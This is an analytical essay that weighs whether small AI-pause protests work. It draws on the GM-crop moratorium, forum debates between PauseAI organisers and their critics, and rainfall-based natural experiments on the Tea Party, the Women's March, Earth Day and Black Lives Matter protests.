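Harrison did not credit the protesters alone. Mad cow disease became a scandal in March 1996, the month GM crops arrived in Europe, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep the following February. These events made people distrust food regulators and feel uneasy about genetics, although neither involved GM food. Seifert (2006), in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public*, observes that controversies over GM food broke out in several EU countries almost simultaneously. If local protesters had been the main cause, the dates would probably have varied more between countries. Shared shocks explain the timing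 better, although Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth also campaigned across borders.

*The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* attributes the difference between the two continents mainly to a broader change in how Europe regulated risk. American rules on health, safety and the environment were usually stricter until the mid-1980s, after which many European rules overtook them. On this account, GM crops would have met tougher regulation in Europe even without the costumed protests, though perhaps not a complete halt.

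At the time, the EU's procedures gave reluctant governments unusual power. *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU* (Tiberghien and Papic, 2006) describes how Austria, Luxembourg and Italy banned a GM maize that the EU had just approved. Scientific committees found the Austrian and Luxembourg bans unjustified, but the member states' ministers declined to overturn them. Greece, France and a few other governments later pushed the moratorium through. The protesters had allies in several member governments. *Towards meaningful moratorium on GMO* notes that Finland and Italy had Green environment ministers, and that the Greens had just taken over Germany's environment and health ministries.

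GM companies needed official approval to sell anything, so a handful of governments could stop them by withholding it. AI companies don't generally need a government's permission to train a new model, so development continues when officials hesitate. AI protesters therefore need governments to do something new, which usually takes more political support than getting them to hold back.

### Whether political allies have appeared

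In 2023 Harrison thought that the lack of political allies outweighed every reason for optimism, and that a pause would be hard to win in the short run. Polls already showed that more than half of Americans supported some kind of pause, but no party in power wanted one.

PauseAI has since gained some allies. In early 2025, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, no prominent politician was associated with the group. That changed within about a year, with the politicians' letter to Google DeepMind and the conference in the European Parliament. These are real gains for a small organisation, but the letter did not ask for a pause, and most of the GM campaign's useful allies were ministers. Backbenchers can ask questions in debates, but they can't refuse an approval as the ministers of 1999 could.

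Harrison also doubted that PauseAI could work with campaigners against AI's present-day harms, who tended to distrust talk of extinction. This proved too pessimistic. *Joseph Miller's quick takes* announced the London march of February 2026 as the first coalition protest of this kind, and PauseAI and Pull the Plug brought equal numbers of marchers.

Opponents of data centres might make stronger allies. By October 2026 they had turned a niche local issue into one of America's most visible political fights, according to Blood in the Machine's *Data centers, AI, and the 2026 elections* (2026). A petition with over 1,800 signatures stopped a proposed data centre in a Pennsylvania town, as *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports. But people who don't want a data centre near their homes may be satisfied if the company builds it elsewhere. *Extinction risk is not the right first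 sentence* also cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. If that is right, public anger about AI may be growing while the worry behind most of these protests shrinks.

### The claims the case depends on

The organisers' argument rests on factual claims that could turn out to be false:

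- Most of the people who attend a small protest would not otherwise have spent those hours on something more useful to the cause.
- Journalists cover protests of about thirty people more than their size would suggest, and their stories include the demand.
- People who see or read about such a protest become more willing to discuss or support a pause, and few of them turn against it.
- Politicians treat a small crowd as a sign of wider concern, and don't conclude from its size that hardly anyone cares.
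- Lobbyists get more meetings, or more out of them, because their organisation also protests.
- A group that has held small protests for years can do more after a trigger event than one that starts the day after.
- Somebody with the power to slow AI development is already sympathetic, or will be by the time it matters.

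## The case that small protests are useless or harmful

Critics of small AI protests make two complaints, that a few dozen people can't change anything and that the protests do damage by giving strangers a bad impression of everyone who worries about AI. Many of these critics worry about AI themselves. They argue with the organisers mostly on LessWrong, an online forum for people interested in careful reasoning, and among effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with limited time and money.

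A protest that nobody notices can't put anybody off, so the two complaints are hard to reconcile. Both could still be true of the same protest if it goes unnoticed at the time and an opponent digs up the photographs years later.

### Why a company can ignore thirty people

A company changes course when continuing would hurt it more than stopping. Thirty people on the pavement don't keep anyone from getting to work, and if they all cancelled their subscriptions, the lost revenue would be too small to notice. A legislator elected by tens of thousands of voters has little more reason to worry than the company does, particularly if some of the thirty live in another district. Publicity may not help much either, because the people most likely to read about an AI protest already follow the subject.

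What protesters demand can also limit how many people join them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests about future superintelligence, with hedged demands such as asking each company to pause if all the others do, "can only rally so many people". This creates a difficulty for organisers, because a conditional promise is among the easiest things for a chief executive to grant.

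Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks some critics helped cause the low turnout at her protests. She complained that effective altruists wouldn't come, and that they then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss the idea of a pause. Her complaint may be fair, but staff at an AI company see the same thirty people whatever the reason others stayed away.

### The argument over the hunger strike

Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025 prompted the most detailed argument that such protests are futile. One critic reasoned that a hunger strike can work only by forcing the target to give in or by winning public attention. The critic thought Anthropic clearly would not give in. Wide attention was also very unlikely, in the critic's view, because AI safety was not about to become a major public issue and Anthropic wasn't the best-known company involved. The critic expected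 the strike to impress only people in effective altruism and similar circles who already agreed, worried that it might encourage some of them to starve themselves for the same admiration, and reported the forum post about it to the moderators.

A second critic thought hunger strikes could be powerful, but only if the public already believes the cause is just, because the target then has to choose between giving in and looking cruel. Someone who has never heard that AI might kill everyone has no reason to blame a company for ignoring a hunger striker. The strike shows that one person is very frightened, but the public needs to learn that many scientists are worried, and why.

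A third objection was that a hunger striker's threat gives the company no reason to give in. If he isn't prepared to die, the company can wait. If he is, the movement loses someone who could have done more good alive.

Supporters answered some of these criticisms. They thought Anthropic was a good target precisely because many of its employees cared about safety, and because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken so openly about the risks that he would look inconsistent if he treated a striker badly. Michaël Trazzi, who was fasting outside Google DeepMind, said he was asking its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for a statement that Hassabis could reasonably make, and wasn't trying to make a villain of him. The second critic replied that the companies would almost certainly never all agree to stop unless the US government told them to, so a promise to stop if the others did would be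 empty. A supporter responded that DeepMind might well make the promise because it would lose nothing by doing so, and the protesters could then announce a victory.

Both were probably right about the promise, which would have been easy for DeepMind to make and of little use except as publicity. DeepMind did not make it during the strike.

The prediction about attention did worse. Trazzi gave three interviews within 24 hours, and several national outlets covered the strikes. Nobody measured whether the coverage persuaded readers who had not already been worried, so the critic may still have been right about who would care. The San Francisco Standard found one newcomer beside Reichstadter, Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, aged 71, who was considering a fast herself. She came from outside the usual AI circles, but she was a longtime activist. She had become concerned about AI about three months earlier,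 before the strike began, after talking with Reichstadter and other activists at an immigration protest.

The fear that others would imitate the strike proved correct. Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began their fast within days, though Reichstadter told Futurism (*Defiance AI-o*) that nobody had coordinated the strikes in advance. Trazzi later fainted. The critic considered such imitation harmful, but the chance that others would join was part of Trazzi's purpose.

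### A bad first impression

Thane Ruthenis, in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025), wanted campaigners to do more to reach the general public, but worried that protests were the wrong way to begin. (X-risk means existential risk, which includes human extinction.) If people first heard about the danger from "those crazy fringe protestors", he wrote, it would gravely damage every later attempt to persuade them.

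Ruthenis argues that a protest tells onlookers very little. A flyer can link to a page of expert opinion, but a protest seen from across the road shows only that some strangers oppose something. Placards add little information. Rob Miles, the video maker who discussed protest with Elmore in the dialogue hosted by jacobjacob, had carried a sign that read "Careful Now" because he wasn't sure what else would fit that he could fully endorse. Ruthenis thinks most people are instinctively wary of an organised group with an unfamiliar cause, because it seems unpredictable and wants to impose its will on others. A hostile news article could easily turn that wariness into dislike.

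Ruthenis thought small protests might be useful once enough of the public was worried, since in his model each one can draw in people who would only join an existing crowd. Before then, he argued, a protest can do little more than make bystanders aware of the issue, and it does that badly.

Elmore answered in the comments that this was a strong conclusion with no evidence behind it. She thought Ruthenis was projecting his own associations onto the public, and that hardly anyone outside his circle divides the world into people for and against technology. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she also accuses effective altruists of being afraid to lose "legitimacy" and face among insiders. She may be right about their motives, but people with selfish fears can still correctly predict how a stranger will react.

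Ruthenis replied that many people on these forums shared his concern, which he took as some evidence that the bad associations exist. This evidence is weak because it shows what forum members expect the public to think, and Elmore complained that they misjudge the public.

A PauseAI organiser who welcomes new members summarised what volunteers hear when they hand out flyers. People dislike flyers but become more interested when they hear that the subject is AI. Those who think the volunteers are promoting AI react most coldly at first. Between a quarter and a half are open to the idea of extinction risk or have already heard of it, and most of the others don't argue but pay more attention to unemployment, military uses or deepfakes. The most common objection is that social change is impossible. A British PauseAI protester also met mild reactions, mostly to the group's goals rather than the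 protest. Some people thought the group naive, and a few suspected it of working for Elon Musk.

Ruthenis told the organiser this was the kind of information he had been looking for. It makes it look unlikely that many people are horrified by protesters. But volunteers hear mainly from people who stop to talk, and someone who finds them alarming will probably cross the road. One person with a flyer also looks less threatening than thirty people chanting. Another commenter pointed out that even writing on a clipboard while someone is speaking could change their answer.

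The organiser added that a group can look extreme and still help its cause, citing Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for blocking roads. The organiser used to dislike its methods but was reminded each time that they agreed with its aims. People in that position may join a more moderate group instead. Ruthenis admitted that he hadn't considered this. But it works only on people who already sympathise, and he was worried about those who had never heard of the issue.

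Ruthenis was writing in early 2025, before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made the risk of human extinction from AI a widely reported story in September 2026. Today, probably fewer people first encounter the idea through a picket outside an AI office.

### Looking like activists

Another LessWrong writer objected to the style of PauseAI's protests more than to their size. The writer argued that the public increasingly associates activists with damaging paintings, blocking roads and lying about opponents, and so distrusts anyone who looks like an activist. The writer accepted that PauseAI does none of these things and that its members are good, thoughtful people, but said it uses the slogans and imagery of groups that do. The writer thought these would soon repel more people than they attracted, if they didn't already, and that the money would be better spent on almost anything else.

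If this is right, good behaviour can't fully protect a small protest, because onlookers judge it by what other groups have done. When the British protester asked for evidence that people see activists this way, the reply relied on a general impression. Others in the discussion suspected that people judge activists mainly by whether they share the cause, so the same conduct can seem brave or sinister. If so, people with no opinion yet, whom both sides most want to reach, are the most likely to judge by appearances.

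PauseAI's resemblance to other movements is partly deliberate. The British protester said the group borrowed Extinction Rebellion's look to help people understand immediately what was going on and to get better pictures. Experiments have found that extreme protests lose support, but those experiments tested tactics such as blocking highways, which PauseAI forbids.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

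Ruthenis also predicted that AI companies would try to link protesters with violent extremists such as the Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs in a campaign against modern technology. Companies had an opportunity to do this after 10 April 2026, when somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, one of which moderators found ambiguous and warned him about. He had no role in the group and had never attended one of its events.

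Some commentators made the connection anyway. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears* (2026) at first described the man as a likely follower of PauseAI, and later added the group's denial. The RealClearMarkets opinion article *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) claimed that "the AI doomers" in general had begun attacking technology companies. Garry's List grouped the firebombing with a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis councillor and with threats that a former Stop AI member had allegedly made against OpenAI staff the previous November. Fortune (2026) reported that some pundits also blamed critical journalists, and others Altman's own apocalyptic language.

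Ruthenis was therefore right that people would make this link, but OpenAI did not make it in the statement KRDO quoted. The company condemned the violence and called "a robust debating of ideas" an important part of a healthy democracy.

The pickets also probably made little difference. The suspect's connection to PauseAI was a chat server, which a group that never protested might also have run. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, pointed Goldman to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds a sign saying that humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI. Weiss-Blatt accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but blamed talk of imminent extinction for radicalising anxious young people. That objection is to the message, and applies equally to books and podcasts that carry it.

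PauseAI concludes the opposite, that frightened people are more dangerous when they have no peaceful group to join. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". The case doesn't settle this, because the suspect had access to such a group for two years and never took part in its campaigns.

The attack took some of Elmore's time away from the Capitol rally. She was travelling to Washington to prepare for it when reporters began asking her about the firebombing. The rally still went ahead.

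### Who has to prove what

Ruthenis asked Elmore for evidence that protests like PauseAI's help their causes, and questioned why she hadn't run polls or studied how bystanders react. Elmore said that there was no good dataset and that there would never be experimental proof, because even successful campaigns involve too many other influences. She was still confident in her understanding of social change, and thought the claim that protests backfire was the one with nothing to support it.

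The burden of proof reasonably falls on the organisers, because they are asking volunteers for their time, and if they leave a bad impression, researchers and lobbyists who never agreed to the protest will suffer too. But the organisers believe that AI development is heading for disaster, so they see staying at home as a gamble that also needs justifying. They can add that nobody demands such proof for other tactics. Ruthenis himself thought that nearly all the AI researchers who cared about the question had already made up their minds, and that more alarming papers wouldn't move them.

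It seems fairest to ask for evidence both from organisers who promise that protests will often change policy and from critics who say protests ruin later attempts at persuasion. Neither side had much in this exchange. The lack of evidence that protests backfire is also less reassuring than Elmore suggested, since hardly anyone had looked for it at protests of this size.

### What the critics need to be right about

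The futility objection depends on these claims:

- Executives and officials respond only to people who can cost them money or votes.
- Most people who notice a small protest, in the street or in the news, already agree with it.
- Taking part doesn't lead people to do more for the cause afterwards.

The harm objection depends on others:

- A substantial number of people first meet the idea of AI risk through a protest.
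- Thirty lawful protesters look strange or threatening to them, and the impression lasts.
- Opponents can link a group that protests to violent extremists more easily than one that only lobbies.
- A small protest puts off more people than it prompts to act.

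## Rainfall studies of protest

Elmore told her critics that there would never be experimental proof that protests work, and no researcher has ever randomly assigned protests to towns. Comparing places that had large protests with places that had small ones is a poor substitute, because large crowds gather where many people already agree with them. If a town holds a big anti-tax rally and later votes for tax cuts, its residents' existing opinions could explain both.

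Rain partly solves this problem. Some people who meant to go to a rally stay at home when it rains, so two towns with the same politics can have crowds of different sizes by chance. A study that uses chance differences like this, instead of a researcher assigning groups at random, is called a natural experiment. Five such studies, all about protests in the United States, provide the best evidence on whether protest changes votes and opinions.

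### How rain can stand in for a lottery

The most detailed of the five studies is *Do Political Protests Matter?*, by Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013). It covers the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, whose supporters held rallies in more than 500 places on Tax Day, 15 April 2009. The date was fixed long in advance, so organisers could not wait for better weather.

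Wetter parts of the country vote differently from drier ones, so simply comparing rainy counties with dry ones would mislead. Madestam and colleagues used weather records from 1980 onwards to estimate each county's usual chance of rain on an April day, and compared counties with similar chances. Among those counties, where it rained on 15 April was close to random.

The calculation has two stages. The first estimates how much rain shrinks the crowd:

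*P* = *a* × *R* + controls + error

*P* is the percentage of a county's population that protested. *R* is 1 if at least a tenth of an inch of rain fell there that day, and 0 otherwise. The controls are other facts about the county, such as its usual chance of rain, population, income and past votes. If rain keeps people at home, *a* is negative.

The second stage relates a later outcome, *Y*, to the turnout that the first stage predicts, written *P̂*:

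*Y* = *b* × *P̂* + controls + error

*Y* might be the percentage of the population that voted Republican. Actual protest turnout depends partly on how strongly local people feel, which also affects how they vote. Predicted turnout differs between otherwise similar counties only because of the rain, so *b* should measure the effect of the extra protesters on *Y*.

Rain is the instrument, the chance factor that isolates the effect of protest size. Because it is recorded only as yes or no, the two-stage estimate is simply the difference in votes divided by the difference in protesters. Rain reduced the share of the population protesting by 0.082 percentage points. In the November 2010 midterm election, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 points lower where it had rained on Tax Day. Dividing 1.04 by 0.082 gives between 12 and 13 Republican votes for each additional protester.

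The division is valid only if rain affected the vote solely through protest turnout, a condition economists call the exclusion restriction. If rain also kept reporters at home, for example, the calculation would attribute to protest turnout an effect that was partly due to reduced press coverage. Madestam and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and added that rain may make a rally duller and leave even those who attend less inspired.

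Researchers who doubt the condition can make a weaker claim, that good weather on the day of the rally made a difference later. This claim doesn't give a number of votes per protester. It still requires rain to have mattered through its effect on the rally, but rain may have changed more about the rally than the size of the crowd.

The method also measures only the effect of people who come when it is dry and stay away when it is wet. People who would turn out in any weather don't affect the estimate, so these studies provide little evidence about the most committed protesters, including those who keep long vigils.

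### The Tea Party and the 2010 election

Madestam and colleagues had data for 2,758 counties, and it rained in 588 of them. Estimates of the number of protesters nationwide range from 440,000 to 810,000. Rainy and dry counties had voted similarly in 2006 and 2008, as expected if the rain fell by chance.

Rain cut attendance by about half. By 2010, counties that had stayed dry had about 13 percent more local Tea Party organisers. Their Tax Day rallies that year were also roughly twice as large, although the previous year's weather gave people no direct reason to attend or stay away. In a survey taken weeks before the midterm, people in dry districts were about 6 percentage points more likely to support the movement strongly, compared with an average of 12 percent. They were also more likely to oppose higher taxes on incomes above $250,000.

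The number of Democratic votes barely changed, so the rallies seem to have worked mainly by getting more Republican voters to the polls. The estimate of about twelve votes per protester is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 4 to 21. Madestam and colleagues also estimated that the protests produced 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes nationwide, or only about seven per protester. Either figure means that the rallies influenced many people who did not attend. The local groups had a year and a half to recruit, raise money and talk to their neighbours, so protesters didn't have to win all those votes on the day.

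The rallies also seem to have affected Congress. The American Conservative Union, a lobby group, gives each member of the House of Representatives a yearly score from 0 to 100, based on how often the member sided with it in selected roll-call votes. Members from dry districts scored 2 to 3 points higher than members from rainy ones in 2009, and 3 to 4 points higher in 2010. The 2010 difference equals about one extra conservative vote out of the 24 counted that year. The change is small compared with the 85-point gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, but it came from members who were already in office.

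Democrats from dry districts were also about 9 percentage points more likely to retire before the election. This result is less convincing because only about a dozen of the 256 Democrats (about 5 percent) retired.

Madestam and colleagues used the timing of votes in Congress to test how the rallies had worked. If the rallies had only shown politicians what voters already thought, politicians could have allowed for the effect of rain on turnout, and any mistake should have faded as they learned more about their voters. The gap in congressional votes between rainy and dry districts didn't shrink between 2009 and 2010. The researchers concluded that the rallies had also built local organisations and changed opinions. This supports organisers who value a protest for the people it recruits, provided that a small one can recruit in the same way.

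### The Women's March

About three million people joined the Women's March on 21 January 2017, the day after Donald Trump became president. Larreboure and González tried to repeat the Tea Party analysis in *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election* (2021), but found that rain didn't predict how many people marched. If anything, slightly more people turned out where it rained.

They therefore used an algorithm to select the best predictor of turnout from 50 measures of unusual weather, and it selected temperature. Fewer people marched where the day was unusually warm for January, perhaps because they had more pleasant things to do outdoors. A typical rise above the normal temperature reduced the share of the population marching by 0.43 percentage points, compared with an average share of about 1 percent.

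Having an extra 1 percent of a county's population march in 2017 raised the vote share of women and ethnic-minority candidates in the 2018 House elections by about 13 points, or some 3,000 votes in the average county. Most of the gain went to white women. Women from both parties benefited about equally, and the Democratic Party's overall share didn't change. Counties with more marchers in 2017 also had more in 2018.

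Thirteen points is a very large effect. Part of it may reflect who stood for election rather than a change in what voters wanted, because people can vote for a woman only if one is on the ballot. Letting an algorithm choose among 50 instruments also increases the risk of finding one that fits by luck. Larreboure and González checked for this using the temperature on the same date in each of the six previous years, which should not have affected how many people marched in 2017, and found no consistent relationship.

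### Earth Day

Between 20 and 25 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day on 22 April 1970. Some protested and marched, while others planted trees, attended teach-ins or picked up litter. In *Every Day Is Earth Day*, Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) asked whether places with bad weather that day were different 10 to 20 years later.

They found that people who were under 20 on Earth Day, and lived where it rained more than usual that day, were less supportive of environmental spending in surveys from 1977 to 1993. About four millimetres of extra rain, a typical departure from the norm, lowered support by a modest 0.08 standard deviations. Among adults of all ages, the effect was weaker and disappeared once the researchers added more controls.

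More surprisingly, wetter places later had more carbon monoxide in the air (an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations) and a larger share of babies born with congenital abnormalities (about 0.13). It is hard to believe without strong evidence that rain on one Wednesday led to birth defects a decade later. The best evidence is Hungerman and Moorthy's finding that rain on other days in April 1970 generally made no difference.

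Albion, Michigan, shows how one day might have lasting effects. Residents cleaned up a stretch of river there on Earth Day, and the city turned it into a park that is still open. The student who led them became a professional environmentalist, although Hungerman and Moorthy point out that he might have done so anyway. The example also shows why the study is an uncertain guide to protest, since a clean-up improves a riverbank even if nobody in power notices.

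The evidence that rain reduced participation is thin too. In the only national survey that asked young adults about activism in 1970, 48 of 1,300 reported taking part in a protest or demonstration that year. The study therefore shows the effect of good weather on Earth Day, but can't provide a reliable estimate of the effect per participant.

### Black Lives Matter and the protests of the 1960s

The protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020 drew an estimated 15 to 26 million people. In *Weather to protest*, Klein Teeselink and Melios used rainfall to study how the protests affected that year's presidential election. They also compared how voting changed over time in counties with and without protests (a difference-in-differences analysis).

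*Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the study covered 3,053 counties and the protests of 26 May to 7 June. The Democratic vote share rose by 1.2 to 1.8 points in counties that had at least one protest. Overall turnout didn't change, so the protests, unlike the Tea Party rallies, seem to have changed people's minds instead of bringing more supporters to the polls. A Gallup survey of 85,106 adults suggested that people moved away from the Democrats just after the protests and moved back over the following weeks. A poll taken in early June could have led a critic to conclude that the protests had backfired.

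The effect was strongest in small, mostly white counties. The researchers suggested that a protest stands out in a small community but can go unnoticed in a big city. If they are right, central San Francisco, where activists have held many of the AI pickets, is a poor place to get local residents' attention.

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), on Black-led protests of the 1960s, uses rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protest on the 1968 presidential election. Wasow found that violent protest lowered the Democratic share of the white vote by about 5.6 points. This result applies to riots and has little bearing on lawful pickets. For nonviolent protest, Wasow instead compared counties that had protests with similar counties that had none, and found a Democratic gain. This evidence is weaker, because counties that look similar may already have been moving in different political directions.

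### Adding the studies together

In 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum reviewed these five studies and pooled some of the results. The writer disclosed having donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and said they would prefer to find that protests work.

The main estimate pooled the Tea Party and the Women's March. For each 1 percent of the population that protested, or more than three million people across the United States, the vote share of the candidates the protest favoured rose by about 12 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.

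Journals tend to publish striking results, so studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished. To see how much this could matter, the reviewer added an imaginary study with no effect for each real one. The estimate fell to 6.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. In a broader pool, which used opinions from the Earth Day study as a stand-in for votes, good weather on the day added 1.6 points of support. Including the imaginary studies reduced this to 0.8 points, which was barely statistically significant.

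Nobody knows whether such unpublished studies exist, so this was a deliberately harsh test. The larger problem is averaging only two studies, especially when one measures votes for Republicans and the other measures votes for women. The reviewer was still 90 percent confident that protests work in some settings, but didn't know whether the finding would apply to smaller or local protests.

### What else the weather does

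Rain does more than reduce the size of protests. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, searched systematically for other ways in which weather could affect the outcomes that these studies measure. Social scientists have used weather as an instrument for many things, and each use implies another route. If one researcher assumes that rain affects votes only by keeping protesters at home, and another assumes that it does so only by keeping people in front of the television, at least one of them must be wrong.

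Mellon reviewed 289 studies and listed 194 routes by which weather could affect an outcome other than through the factor being studied. The list is a reason to doubt every study that uses weather as an instrument, though it doesn't show that all 194 routes matter in each case. Mellon also calculated that effects of a plausible size through these routes would often be enough to overturn published results.

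The objection is strongest when bad weather lasts. A wet year can ruin a harvest, but it is harder to see how one wet day in April could change an election 18 months later, except through something that happened on that day. The Earth Day study deals with the objection best. If rain affected attitudes by some everyday route, rain on 21 April 1970, the day before Earth Day, should have had the same effect as rain on Earth Day itself, but it didn't.

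Comparing dates can't rule out that rain affected outcomes in ways that exist only on the day of the protest, such as through press coverage or the mood of the crowd. In the week of the 2009 rallies, local newspapers in rainy areas ran about one fewer article about the Tea Party, a drop of 20 to 25 percent. Madestam and colleagues thought editors were ignoring small rallies. If so, the drop in coverage resulted from low turnout and doesn't undermine the method. But rain may also have kept reporters away directly, which would be a problem for the method. The same ambiguity affects a German study, *Right-Wing Protest and Hate Crimes* (Sardoschau and Casanueva-Artís, 2026), which found that right-wing protests on pleasant days drew larger crowds and more media attention, and that hate crimes became more likely afterwards.

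Larreboure and González tested the press route directly by collecting almost 8,000 articles about the Women's March. They found no link between the temperature in a county and the number of articles there. They also calculated that a direct effect of temperature would have to be between 18 and 49 percent of the total effect of the weather, depending on the outcome, to make their results indistinguishable from zero. They considered this reassuring, but 18 percent is a small margin.

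The estimates of votes per protester are therefore less certain than the broader finding that the Tea Party rallies and Earth Day had lasting effects. If some of the Tea Party's gain came from sunnier photographs and happier crowds, each protester added fewer than twelve votes, but the rallies still had an effect.

### Neighbouring counties share their weather

A second criticism is that these studies contain less evidence than they appear to. Rain falls on whole regions at once, so neighbouring counties are not independent observations. If a storm happens to cross a region that is drifting towards the Democrats for other reasons, hundreds of counties will appear to confirm that rain hurts Republicans.

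*Spurious Weather Effects*, a 2015 working paper, reports that standard tests could wrongly detect an effect in up to 99 percent of simulations where rain had none. Another study replayed 73 years of American weather as if each pattern could have fallen on election day. Its summary, *Historical Weather Reveals Bigger Uncertainty in Rainfall's Effect on Turnout*, says the usual calculations may understate how uncertain such results are. One statistician, who otherwise called the Tea Party study a serious analysis, thought it had the equivalent of five or ten independent observations instead of 2,758.

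Madestam and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They allowed counties in the same state to resemble each other, tried margins of error that allowed for links across more than a thousand miles, and repeated the analysis leaving out each state in turn. Their most informative check was a placebo test, which repeats an analysis using a cause that can't have had the effect. They replaced the rain on Tax Day 2009 with the rain on each of 627 April days between 1980 and 2008. None of those days had a Tea Party rally, so if rain on many of them seemed to predict the 2010 results just as well, the original finding could easily be a fluke.

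Only 1 percent of the placebo days had as strong a link with turnout in 2009, in either direction. The figure was about 9 percent for the Republican vote share and for the 2010 voting scores in Congress, so neither result meets the usual 5 percent standard. Both meet it if only days that point in the predicted direction count, which is defensible because the researchers expected rain to hurt the movement. The evidence is stronger when all the outcomes are averaged, because no placebo day showed a larger effect in the predicted direction and only 3 percent showed a larger one in either direction. It is fairly safe to conclude that the rallies helped the Tea Party. The increase in conservative voting in Congress, taken alone, is less certain than the original significance tests suggested.

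The Earth Day study did better. According to the forum reviewer, its placebo tests showed nearly the same uncertainty as its ordinary tests, so shared weather doesn't seem to have inflated the results. For the Women's March, Larreboure and González allowed for links between counties up to 100 kilometres apart and, separately, between counties in the same state. Unusual warmth can easily cover a much larger area, so their margins of error may still be too narrow.

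### The failed test in the Black Lives Matter study

In a 2022 working paper, Klein Teeselink and Melios accounted for the weather that neighbouring counties share by modelling how each county's vote depended on its neighbours' votes. They reported that the conventional method overstated the effect about threefold. Their estimate is therefore more conservative than the Tea Party one, but it also leaves out any real influence a protest had on neighbouring counties.

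However, their placebo test went badly. The forum reviewer found that rain appeared to predict the change in the 2020 vote in six of nine two-week periods without the Floyd protests. Rain in the fortnight from 29 April, a month before the protests, appeared to have almost as large an effect as rain during the protests. Klein Teeselink and Melios suggested that wet Aprils tend to come before wet Junes, so the apparent effect of April's rain was partly the effect of rain during the protests. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if votes in rainy places were shifting differently for reasons unrelated to protest. The reviewer therefore left the study out of the main pooled estimates.

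Another researcher, using rainfall in June 2020, found that the median protest moved the result towards the Republicans by 0.019 percentage points, which is practically nothing. The gain of 1.2 to 1.8 points may still be real, because that estimate comes from comparing counties over time, not from rainfall. The comparison assumes that counties with and without protests would otherwise have moved in parallel. King's College London's headline, *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact on US politics* (2025), is stronger than this evidence supports.

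The table sets out how the four studies of mainly peaceful protest fare against each criticism.

| Study | Other effects of the weather | Weather shared between counties | Placebo tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party (Madestam and colleagues) | Weakens votes per protester more than the claim that the rallies mattered | Mostly withstands it | Strong for all outcomes together, borderline for votes and Congress |
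| Women's March (Larreboure and González) | No link with press coverage, but a modest direct effect could undo one result | Partly addressed | Passed for the six previous years |
| Earth Day (Hungerman and Moorthy) | Withstands everyday routes, but not those special to the day | Withstands it | Passed |
| Black Lives Matter (Klein Teeselink and Melios) | Unresolved | Addressed, at the cost of a much smaller effect | Failed in six of nine periods |

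### Why the results may not apply to a picket

All these findings come from very large protests held across the United States. Even the Tea Party rallies, the smallest of them, drew an average of 815 people in each county that had one. The study measures the effect of rain reducing such a crowd to, say, 400. It doesn't compare thirty people with none, so its estimate of twelve votes per protester can't be used to credit an AI picket of thirty with 360 votes.

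The protests also had advantages that a picket lacks. Each local rally was one of hundreds on the same day, which made national news and gave newcomers something large to join. Their causes were already popular enough to fill streets nationwide. Tea Party supporters could vote for Republicans who shared their views, while most people who want to pause AI have no obvious candidate to support. Researchers have since used the rainfall method in Europe, but the German study mainly found an increase in crime and doesn't show whether protesters win their demands.

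The studies also can't detect the kind of influence an AI picket is most likely to have. Five people outside an office in Brussels could hope for an article in Politico, but not for a measurable change in the local vote. The studies compare rainy places with dry ones, so if a protest gets onto the national news and changes opinion everywhere by the same amount, they will show no effect.

Researchers could not easily run a rainfall study of AI protests. They would need protests in hundreds of places on the same day, reliable crowd counts, and an outcome that varied from place to place. The walkouts of October 2026 came closest, but a few storms could have covered most of the rallies, and a company's decision to train a new model does not vary by county.

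## Whether protest needs large numbers

The rainfall studies compare large crowds with somewhat smaller ones, so they don't show whether protests below a certain size achieve nothing. Many activists think the size that matters is 3.5 percent of the population. Stop AI plans to bring that share of Americans into peaceful protest, based on research by Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard. An organiser quoted in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) called the figure "kind of a golden rule".

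The 3.5 percent claim is that no government has withstood a campaign in which at least 3.5 percent of the population actively took part at the peak. Some activists treat this as a guarantee of victory. A sceptic could also treat it as a minimum and conclude that every AI protest so far has been futile.

### Where the figure comes from

According to Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth had studied terrorism and civil war and suspected that only violence had ever brought about major political change. When challenged at a workshop, Chenoweth expected to prove this was true. Chenoweth and a colleague, Maria Stephan, collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that the nonviolent ones were about twice as likely to succeed.

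Every campaign in the data aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. According to Commons Library, a website for activists, a campaign counted as a success only if it achieved its whole aim within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the result. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (Matthews, 2020) gives a looser time limit of two years after the campaign ended. Campaigns that won major concessions but not their whole aim counted as limited successes.

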